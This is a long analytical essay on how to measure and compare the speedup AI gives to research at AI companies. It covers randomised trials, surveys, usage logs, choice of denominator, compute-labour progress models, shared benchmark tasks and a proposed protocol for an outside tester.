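Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their code very well, worked in large and complex codebases, got unreliable suggestions from the AI (they accepted fewer than 44%), and relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Several of these causes are specific to the setting. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean AI slows down developers elsewhere, or that later models would slow down these developers.

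The trial was also small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. If two companies each ran a trial this precise, their results would have to differ by about 26 percentage points before we could be confident that the companies differed.

### Why METR's follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across a wider range of projects. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

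METR doesn't trust these numbers, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

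A developer might have eight tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI makes her 3.0 times as fast on the full list. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it measures a speedup of 1.1. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias, but in this example a fifth of the tasks account for nearly all the time saved. But if she would never have spent 20 hours on either long task, 3.0 overstates how much AI helps her.

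The trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the trial very weak evidence of how much more and is now changing the design.

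### Whether a result holds at another company

The same tool can have different effects at different companies, so even a perfect trial at Google wouldn't directly measure how much AI helps at Anthropic. In trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, access to an assistant that suggests code raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. But Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) notes that this figure pools three experiments with differing results. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* cites estimates that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

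Differences in staff could explain some of this. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), most of the 26% came from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. If we know each group's gain, we can adjust for the mix of staff by direct standardisation, which weights each group's gain at company A by that group's share of company B's work before AI.

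Suppose a trial at company A finds that AI raises juniors' output by 40% and seniors' by 5%. If each group does half of A's work, the overall gain is 22.5%. If juniors do only a fifth of the work at company B, the expected gain there is 12%.

This works only if juniors at B would gain as much as juniors at A, and likewise for seniors. That could fail if B's code is older or its reviewers are stricter. A trial would therefore have to record everything that changes the effect of AI and also differs between the companies, including experience, familiarity with the code, the age and size of the codebase, and the kind of task. Splitting the results by so many characteristics requires a large trial. Dividing the 246 tasks in Becker and colleagues' trial by four characteristics with two values each would give 16 groups of about 15 tasks.

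A trial should also record how much people use the AI they can access. If AI raises the output of those who use it by 20% at both companies, but 80% of developers use it at A and only 40% at B, giving everyone access raises output by 16% at A and 8% at B. The gap comes entirely from the difference in how many developers use the AI. Becker and colleagues checked usage with screen recordings, which showed developers using AI on about five in six of the tasks where they were allowed to.

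Adjusting for differences in staff and tasks doesn't correct for differences in the AI itself. Companies like Anthropic use internal models that nobody else has, so trials at different companies test different tools. Results also depend on which tools the comparison group can use. METR banned AI autocomplete in the tasks without AI but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. A company that let its comparison group use last year's model would measure a smaller effect for that reason alone.

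### Trials when everyone uses AI

Reluctance to work without AI, which spoiled METR's second trial, is probably stronger at AI companies, where some researchers rarely write code by hand any more. A trial also wastes more of people's time as AI gets better. If AI makes a task three times as fast, it would have saved two of every three hours that people spend on the task without it.

AI also affects developers who don't use it. Suppose half of a company's developers use agents and submit far more code. Reviewers fall behind, so the other half also wait longer for reviews. A comparison between the halves doesn't show this delay, because it affects both. Randomising whole teams instead of individual developers would help if each team reviews its own code, but the result would be less precise because there are far fewer teams than developers.

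METR is considering several other designs:

- Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to accept working without AI.
- Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI, and several companies could use the same tasks.
- Assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout would remove the choice of tasks, but it would put even more people off taking part and make effects harder to detect.

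AI companies could also stagger access to new models, drawing lots to decide which teams get the next internal model a month early. Nobody would have to give up AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part. The trial would measure how much the new model speeds up work compared with the old one, not compared with working without AI. Multiplying the results of successive trials could give an estimate of the total speedup, but the errors would compound. For example, three speedups of 1.2 multiply to about 1.7, but if each could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, the total could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2.

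Researchers can also study staggered adoption that wasn't randomised. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studies code repositories that adopted agents in different months. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in output at repositories that adopted agents with the change over the same months at similar ones that hadn't. It gives the wrong answer if the early adopters were about to speed up anyway, for example because they had just hired more people.

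Safety restrictions could provide similar evidence, because they take effect on a known date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power its reinforcement-learning work used on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. A company that withdrew a coding model from its researchers could compare their output before and after, but it would have to allow for researchers switching to other models.

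### Comparing and combining the three methods

| Method | What it measures | Main error | Is the error likely to differ between companies? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | How much staff believe AI helps them | People misjudge what they would have done without AI | Yes, with the wording, who answers and attitudes to the company's product | Low: a few minutes per person |
| Usage logs | Activity and, with a classifier, success at the tasks agents receive | No comparison without AI | Yes, with computing power, tools and rules for exclusions, though companies could agree on the rules | Low once the tools keep records, but someone must check the classifier |
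| Randomised trials | The effect of AI on the people and tasks in the trial | Keen users and tasks that suit AI stay out | Yes, and it is probably largest where staff rely most on AI | High: about $74,000 in developers' pay for METR's 2025 trial, going by its hours and hourly rate |

The error in trials could distort rankings of companies. If AI helps most at the company whose staff are least willing to work without it, trials will understate the gain most at the company where it is largest.

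The strongest method is to give staff access to a new model at different times, in an order set by lottery, and to keep detailed logs. The company can then compare staff who have the model with those still waiting for it. The logs show who used the model, which tasks they finished and how much of the work they later had to redo. Two companies that did this with the same rules could compare how much each one's latest model helped its own staff.

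A company can also use a small trial to correct a large survey, by asking the trial's participants how much AI sped them up and comparing their answers with the measured speedup. The developers in METR's 2025 trial estimated a speedup of 1.25, but the measured figure was 0.84, so their estimates were about 1.5 times too high. A company could divide its other survey answers by the ratio from its own trial, provided that the rest of its staff misjudge their speedup by the same factor. It would have to repeat the trial as its models improved.

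Surveys and usage logs are weaker evidence than a trial, even when they agree, because enthusiasm can raise both the gains staff report and the amount of code they write. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR had staff surveys, counts of code and pull requests, records of spending on agents, about 15 interviews and benchmark scores, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the staff surveys as very weak evidence.

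METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but ruling out one explanation is less convincing than a comparison with similar teams that lack the AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic could measure how much its next internal model helps teams by giving it to randomly chosen teams first, but not how much faster its models improve as a result, because every team's work goes into the same models.

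## Choosing a denominator: researchers, compute or money

A company that knows exactly how long its agents ran still has to choose a denominator, the quantity it divides the total by. OpenAI used a workday of human labour for its August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays and a researcher's calendar day for its October figure of 5.7. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts the 3.1 to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day. OpenAI also values its agents' work at API prices, the prices outside developers pay to use its models. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

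Here are two invented firms that do the same mix of tasks, so that differences in task mix play no part.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 300 |
| Chips | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| R&D spending a year | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Agent-workdays a day | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Agent-workdays per researcher | 3 | **4** |
| Agent-workdays per 1,000 chips | **30** | 20 |
| Agent-workdays per $1 million of yearly R&D spending | 0.6 | 0.6 |

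B can correctly say that its researchers use agents more, and A can correctly say that it runs more agents per chip. The two are equal per dollar spent. B has twice as many chips per researcher as A, so it would need more than twice A's agent-workdays per researcher to lead per chip as well.

### Researchers

OpenAI's count of researchers includes support staff. Chan and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose a narrower headcount that leaves out business, operations, marketing and legal staff, as well as people who build products on existing AI systems. It breaks the rest down by team and seniority. If 200 of firm A's 1,000 researchers were support staff who ran no agents, excluding them would raise A's figure from 3 to 3.75, close to B's 4.

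Counting contractors could close the gap. If B used 100 full-time contractors to run experiments and didn't count them among its 300 researchers, including them would lower its figure to 3. Part-time research matters too, which is why official R&D statistics use full-time equivalents. If B's researchers spent a quarter of their time on products, B would have the equivalent of 225 full-time researchers, with 5.3 agent-workdays for each.

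The unit of time also matters. A researcher who works five eight-hour days a week supplies five workdays of labour in seven calendar days, so 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about 8 per workday. For someone who works 60 hours a week, it is only 5.3 per eight-hour workday. Assuming a 40-hour week, OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 per workday is about 2.2 per calendar day, which falls between the starting level of 0.5 that iXBT reports and October's 5.7. The three figures can therefore be read as a rough trend, provided that OpenAI counted the same people and the same agents each time.

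AI can also change the number of researchers. If B dismissed 100 people because agents could do their work, and the agents ran no longer than before, its figure would rise from 4 to 6. Chan and colleagues treat falling headcount as a possible sign of automation, but note that it could also reflect funding or a change of strategy. They think headcount might even rise as long as research depends on people for something, such as high-level direction. At OpenAI, the workweeks that staff documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires. New staff who haven't started using agents yet would lower the ratio even if everyone else used them more.

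OpenAI's record number of experiments in August is an average per active experimenter, which presumably excludes people who ran none. The average could therefore rise even as the total fell. For example, if 50 researchers run 18 experiments each and another 30 run 3 each, the average is 12.4. If the 30 then stop experimenting and the others carry on as before, the total falls from 990 to 900 but the average rises to 18.

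Use of agents is also very uneven, so the choice of average matters, as it did in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. OpenAI reported in June that the heaviest 1% of users across the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work each per day. For researchers, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives a rise in median daily spending from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and from $11,000 to $23,000 at the 90th percentile. In October, then, a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and the next four tenths used at least $2,400. The mean must have been at least

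$$0.1 \times 23{,}000 + 0.4 \times 2{,}400 = 3{,}260$$

dollars, which is 36% above the median even if the other half used nothing.

### Compute

Chips are harder to count than people because companies use them for both research and products. Chan and colleagues' metric for the distribution of compute instead measures how many calculations a company performs for each activity: the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for the company's own staff) and external deployment. Only external deployment is product use. If serving customers takes 20,000 of A's chips and 30,000 of B's, A has 80,000 left for research and B has 30,000. B then runs more agent-workdays per 1,000 research chips than A, 40 compared with 37.5.

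The chips may also differ in speed. If each of A's chips were twice as fast as B's, A's 80,000 chips would equal 160,000 of B's, and A's figure would fall to about 19 agent-workdays per 1,000 chips. Counting calculations instead of chips corrects the denominator, but faster chips can also lower the numerator, because an agent could finish the same task sooner and the company would record fewer agent-workdays for it. OpenAI says that Jalapeño, a chip it designed to run models, completes requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster than the commercial systems it tested, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*.

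Agents and experiments also compete for the same chips, which is a more basic problem. Company A could double its agent-workdays per chip by moving chips from experiments to agents, but this might slow its research. A high figure shows that a company gives agents a lot of its compute, which isn't necessarily a good decision.

Narrower compute denominators are even less stable. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on other classes of model rose by 17.2%, while the total hardly changed. Any figure calculated per chip assigned to Astra would have changed sharply that week, even if AI had helped just as much as before.

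Chan and colleagues warn that companies with different research workflows could sort their compute into different categories. They also rate this information as highly sensitive, since rivals would learn from it how many resources a company has and how productively it uses them. Many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024, so outsiders can rarely calculate a figure per chip.

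### Money

Money puts people, chips and agents in one unit, but the result depends on the prices chosen. OpenAI uses API list prices, which it doesn't pay. The $2,400 of agent work that the median researcher used each day in October comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If running the models cost OpenAI a quarter of the list price, the true expense would be $150,000. For a researcher who earned $400,000, the agents would cost 1.5 times her salary at list prices, but less than half of it at OpenAI's own cost.

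Internal costs can change even when list prices don't. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, a saving that list prices wouldn't reflect. List prices can still be the better measure for a company that is short of chips, because every chip its agents use is one it can't rent to a customer. An unreleased model has no list price, so the company would have to choose a price for it.

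A new model can also raise spending without much change in how long agents run. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending stayed at around $150 from June into July, then climbed steeply to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Median spending rose about sixteenfold from June to October, while average agent running time per researcher rose elevenfold over a longer period, from May to October. Comparing a median with an average may explain part of the difference, but more expensive models would also make spending rise faster than running time.

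Figures in money also need to cover the same dates to be comparable. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* uses the same API prices. Spending that doubles every month grows by a third in about 12 days, so a company could report a clearly higher figure than its rival just by publishing two weeks later.

If a company divides by its total R&D spending, the result also depends on whether that spending includes stock, which AI companies use as part of researchers' pay. Suppose B's 300 researchers each received $2 million a year in stock that its $2 billion didn't include. Counting the stock would raise B's R&D spending to $2.6 billion and lower its agent-workdays per $1 million from 0.6 to 0.46. If A already counted stock, A would then lead B instead of tying with it. The value of stock also depends on the company's valuation, so B's spending could rise with its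 valuation even if its research didn't change.

Chan and colleagues propose a different measure based on money, the capital share:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{all R\&D spending, including labour}} \times 100$$

If AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to compute, raising the capital share of R&D spending. Chan and colleagues consider this share one of the easier metrics to collect, because companies already track R&D spending for tax purposes, and standard tax definitions could make companies' figures more comparable. But larger training runs, higher chip prices and wasted compute would also raise it. The share also depends on whether staff costs include stock. If B spent $1.4 billion on research compute, its capital share would be 70% without stock and 54% with it.

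### Why equal speedups can produce unequal progress

How fast a company's AI improves depends on labour and compute together. A common simple model is

$$\text{progress} = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

where *L* is research labour, including whatever AI adds to it, *C* is the compute available for research, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much labour matters. If AI doubles the speed of a company's researchers and its compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^*α* times as fast. That is 1.23 times as fast if *α* is 0.3 and 1.62 times if *α* is 0.7.

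Two companies with equal speedups could therefore progress at different rates if one works on problems that need large experiments and the other on problems that mostly need good code. Their compute may also grow at different rates. If *α* is 0.5, a company that doubles its research labour progresses 1.41 times as fast, but one that also doubles its compute progresses twice as fast.

The model allows labour to replace compute without limit, which may be too optimistic. If the elasticity of substitution is instead 0.5, with equal weights, doubling labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast, close to the original model's 1.41. But ten times as much labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, rather than 3.2, and no amount of labour could make it more than twice as fast. A formula that works well for today's speedups could therefore be badly wrong about much larger ones.

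### How far compute limits research now

Estimates of how much labour matters differ widely. Several describe how a labour speedup affects progress and can be converted into a value of *α*.

| Estimate | What it says | Implied *α* | Progress if labour doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, research at Anthropic | Labour gain of 2.8x gives 1.8x | 0.57 | 1.48x |
| Redwood Research, research alone | Sets the exponent on labour directly | 0.55 | 1.46x |
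| Redwood Research, overall AI progress | Labour gain of 5.3x gives 2x | about 0.4 | about 1.3x |
| Anthropic, overall AI progress | Labour gain of about 40x gives 2x | about 0.2 | about 1.15x |

The first two estimates concern research alone, while the last two also include the effect of larger training runs, so they are best compared within each pair. Kwa and Redwood Research nearly agree, but Anthropic and Redwood Research differ enough to change forecasts greatly. A tenfold labour speedup would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast at 0.4, but only about 1.6 times as fast at 0.2. All four numbers come from models or judgement, not from an experiment that varied labour and compute separately.

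In November, OpenAI reported a survey asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to iXBT, 101 research staff took part. If either loss would slow a team as much as losing its agents, then 0.7^(1−*α*) = 0.6^*α*, which makes *α* about 0.41. The agents would then make research about 1.23 times as fast, equivalent to having 1.67 times as many people.

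That is a rough inference from two medians. Staff may value colleagues for reasons other than their output, and a team can postpone its large experiments for three months more easily than for three years. It's unclear whether "team compute" includes the chips that run the agents. Still, other companies could easily ask the same question, and respondents would be comparing AI with resources they have actually had more or less of.

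OpenAI's researchers quickly reused the chips that the Astra restrictions freed, which also suggests that compute is scarce. If labour had been the only limit, many of those chips would probably have stood idle. But the chips' new uses may have been much less valuable than the work on Astra, so we can't infer how much a chip is worth compared with a researcher. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks, which would mean that *α* falls over time.

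Economists and forecasters disagree about where this leads. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu, who argue that compute and cognitive labour are complements in frontier experiments, so adding one is of limited use without adding the other. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI R&D alone probably won't accelerate AI progress. By contrast, Eth and Davidson explore whether better software could keep accelerating progress without more chips. The key question is whether automated researchers could learn as much from smaller experiments. If they could, a fixed stock of chips would limit them much less.

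We can't work out the labour speedup from the rate of progress unless we already know *α*. METR (2026) points out that working out AI's contribution from that rate also requires estimates of what human research and training compute contributed, and that progress only becomes visible once a new model exists. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, according to Infobae, citing the news site The Defiant, the pace of improvement was 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would take a labour speedup of about 2 if *α* were 0.7, or about 6 if it were 0.3. Even the 12x that some Anthropic staff reported would fit if *α* were about 0.2, although they were comparing themselves with having no AI, and Anthropic already used AI during METR's baseline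 period.

### Which denominator suits which question

Human labour is the right denominator for measuring how much AI work each person has to direct and check. With 24.8 hours of agent time for every human workday, a researcher who spent her whole day reading agents' logs would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. For this purpose, the count should include everyone who supervises agents and no one else.

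To find out whether a company is moving compute from experiments to agents, we should divide the compute its agents use by its total research compute, with both measured in calculations. Money is the best denominator for finding out whether AI is replacing people in the budget, as long as the company uses its own costs and includes stock in employees' pay.

But judging which company is likely to advance faster doesn't require a denominator. A small company with impressive figures per researcher could still be far behind a large one with ordinary figures. A's agents do two and a half times as much work in total as B's, and A also has more researchers and chips. Even if agents made A's researchers only 3 times as fast and B's 4 times as fast, A would progress about twice as fast as B under the formula with *α* at 0.5. This assumes that both companies have equally good ideas, which can't be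 checked by counting inputs.

Companies' safety thresholds mix these questions up. As Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI's threshold for "High" self-improvement is a model that helps each researcher as much as an excellent mid-career engineer working as their assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI asked 28 researchers something similar, and Infobae reports that 27 preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Anthropic's threshold is based on the overall pace of progress, and is met when two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one. If giving every researcher an assistant doubled research labour, OpenAI's threshold would correspond to progress 1.23 to 1.62 times as fast, for *α* between 0.3 and 0.7. Doubling the pace would take a labour speedup of 2.7 to 10 times. A model could therefore be well past OpenAI's threshold but far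 short of Anthropic's.

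## Shared test tasks and outside measurement

If staff at several companies attempted the same reference tasks under the same rules, an outside tester could estimate the error in each company's figures and correct for it.

Suppose staff at company A report that AI makes them 4 times as fast overall. The tester gives some of them a set of reference tasks and decides by chance which ones they may use AI for. Afterwards they estimate that AI made them 3 times as fast on these tasks, but the tester's timings show that it made them only twice as fast. They overestimated by a factor of 1.5, so the calibrated claim is

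$$4 \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 2.7$$

Staff at company B report a 3x speedup overall, which is less than company A's staff report. On the shared test tasks, B's staff estimate a 2x speedup, and the measured timings also show 2x. Because the estimate matches the timings, B's overall figure stays at 3x, which is higher than A's adjusted figure.

Like a correction based on a company's own trial, this one assumes that staff misjudge speedups on their ordinary work in the same way as on the test, which may be false. A reference task has a clear end and staff judge it minutes after finishing, while in a survey they judge months of work, some of which nobody would have done without AI. The correction will also be wrong if A's staff overestimate some speedups by a larger factor than others. To check this, the tester needs tasks that AI speeds up by different amounts. If A's staff estimate 2x when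 the measured speedup is 1.5x, and 5x when it is 3x, their estimates are 1 less than twice the true speedup, so an estimate of 4x corresponds to a true speedup of 2.5x.

### Methods from exams and laboratories

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different papers in different years. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, link the papers by putting some of the same questions, called anchor questions, in each. AI companies could likewise use mostly tasks that resemble their own research, as long as they share some anchor tasks.

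Suppose AI makes staff 2 times as fast at A and 2.5 times as fast at B on the shared anchor tasks. On each company's own tasks, the speedup is 3 times at A and 2.5 times at B. The speedup for A's staff is therefore 1.5 times as large on A's own tasks as on the anchors. If the same ratio held for B's staff, they would be 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 times as fast on A's tasks, compared with 3 times for A's staff. B would be ahead, although A has the higher figure on its own tasks. Psychometricians drop an anchor question that one group finds easier for an irrelevant reason, such as having seen it before. A tester would likewise have to drop any task that was in one company's training data.

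Laboratories check their instruments in comparison rounds. An organiser sends each laboratory a portion of the same sample, such as drinking water, to measure by its usual method, then compares the results with a reference value. AI companies could do the same with the classifiers that judge whether their agents succeeded. The organiser would send every company the same records of agents at work, having already established which attempts succeeded.

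For example, A's classifier might recognise 95% of the real successes but also count 25% of the failures as successes. B's might recognise 85% and wrongly count 5%. If a classifier recognises a share *r* of successes and wrongly counts a share *w* of failures, then

$$\text{true success rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - w}{r - w}$$

If A reports a success rate of 46% on its own work, the true rate is 30%. If B reports 40%, the true rate is 44%. This test needs no staff time and no company secrets, so it is probably the easiest one to start with.

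Laboratories sometimes take more care over a sample they know is a test, so some organisers disguise test samples as routine ones. Processed samples can also behave differently from natural ones, which makes the comparison misleading. Shared test records would have to resemble each company's real work closely enough that the company's classifier makes its usual mistakes.

### Tasks that already exist

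*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many tests of AI research skills. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven engineering problems from machine learning research, under time limits. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published studies using their code and data. Both use automatic scoring, so every company could apply the same rules cheaply.

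METR's time-horizon tasks are software tasks sorted by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic, this was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The tasks could also help compare OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's success rates, which depend on estimates of how long each task would take a person. If both companies' classifiers estimated the lengths of METR's tasks, their errors could be compared directly.

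Anthropic runs its own test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these gains depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved and are not real-world training speedups.

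The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how much the starting point matters. Participants have made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, according to The Decoder. When METR had six AI models continue from an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, the models made only small contributions. METR also estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, to make training another 1% faster. At that rate, an agent that made training 3% faster would have done the equivalent of about 48 hours of human work. But METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and much of the time went into ideas that failed.

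| Task | What it could link | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Staff with and without AI at different companies | Only seven problems, all with automatic scores |
| Time-horizon tasks | Companies' estimates of task length, and their success rates | Too few long tasks for the best models |
| CORE-Bench | AI systems' ability to reproduce results | The best models already score near the maximum |
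| Anthropic's training-code task | Successive models, and models with a skilled person | The result depends on the starting code |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Agents' results with human hours and money | The human cost is very uncertain |

### From a model's score to a team's speedup

The 52x figure measures how much faster a piece of code runs, not how much time Claude saves a researcher or how much it speeds up Anthropic's research. Suppose a researcher needs six hours to make the code run 4x faster on her own, and half an hour with Claude. Her speedup on this task is 12x. If such work took up 5% of her time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, her overall speedup would be about 1.05x.

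A model can also speed up a team without being able to do research alone. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that companies can speed up research more easily by automating parts of it than by automating the whole process. If so, tests of whole projects will miss most of the acceleration. The title goes too far, because a model that could do whole projects well would surely speed up a company. But a model that scores low on such a test could still speed up research a lot.

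Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a publishable paper. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

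The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. They started with reasonable hypotheses but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, poorly designed tests. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, except that it spent its budget in just over two days.

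These findings come from only five runs, two of them pilots, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Still, the study is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could do much more of the engineering that research needs than of the judgement. A researcher who supplied the judgement herself might have finished either project much sooner with the agents' help, but the study didn't measure that.

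A shared test project doesn't help rank companies if every agent fails it or every agent passes it. A reviewer's detailed scores would distinguish the agents better than acceptance or rejection, but reviewers disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### One model, two harnesses

Results also depend on the harness, the software that runs a model and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

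The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two scores also come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scores 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. With reasoning switched off, it scores 96.7% with the second harness.

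OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is about 8 times Sol's, but the press comparison put the ratio at nearly 13.

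ARC Prize now publishes both scores because a common harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while a company's own harness shows what its model can do with the tools the company built for it. To calibrate a company's claim about its researchers, the tester should let them use their own tools, since the claim is about working with those tools.

### A protocol for an outside tester

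No company has to reveal its research plans for a shared test, but the tester needs its cooperation and its staff's time. A workable protocol could have seven steps:

1. The tester draws tasks at random from every category of Epoch AI's list. Some are anchor tasks for all companies, and others resemble each company's own work.
2. The tester picks staff at random from those who answered the company's survey, and records who refuses.
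3. A lottery assigns each person's tasks to one of three conditions (trial designers call them arms): no AI, a public model that is the same at every company, or the company's own tools.
4. The company uses the tools its researchers normally use. The tester records the model, the harness, the settings and the amount spent.
5. Staff estimate their speedup after the test, in the same words as the company's survey, and the tester compares their estimates with the timings.
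6. Outside experts grade the finished work without knowing the company or the condition. Staff must correct inadequate work, and the clock keeps running until it passes.
7. The tester registers the analysis in advance and publishes every result. The company can remove confidential details but can't veto the report, and the tester says what kind of information is missing.

Tasks should be sampled randomly because companies could otherwise choose ones that make their AI look good. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models what to do next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says clearly that it picked the first set because the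 researchers had made mistakes, but a company that published only the 64% could make its model seem better than its staff.

The public model in step 3 helps explain differences between companies. Suppose staff at both A and B are twice as fast with their own tools, but with the public model A's staff are 1.5 times as fast and B's are 1.8 times as fast. A's internal tools add a further 33%, while B's add only 11%. B's staff may be better at using AI, or their training may suit the tasks.

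The tester should also hand out tasks in batches and time each batch as a whole. METR (2026) notes that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which complicates measures based on the time each task takes. Suppose three tasks take two hours each without AI. With AI, each takes an hour and a half from start to finish, but a researcher works on all three at once and completes them in two hours. The speedup is about 1.3 for each task but 3 for the batch.

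Good grading is also hard, because graders may recognise AI's writing style and open-ended research needs experts who understand the question in depth. Kirgis and colleagues got that expertise by using the original researchers as graders, but had to give up blind grading. A tester could ask two other experts to grade each piece and publish how often the two disagree.

With 60 tasks under each condition, the test could distinguish a speedup of 2x from one of 4x, but could not rank companies with similar speedups. This assumes that times for comparable work typically vary by a factor of about 1.8, which is a standard deviation of 0.6 in natural logarithms. A measured speedup of 2x would then have a 95% confidence interval from 1.6x to 2.5x. A's calibrated claim of 2.7x could be anywhere from 2.2x to 3.3x, even if its staff's estimates had no sampling error. The speedups measured at two companies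 would have to differ by about 35% before we could be confident that one was higher.

### What outsiders have measured so far

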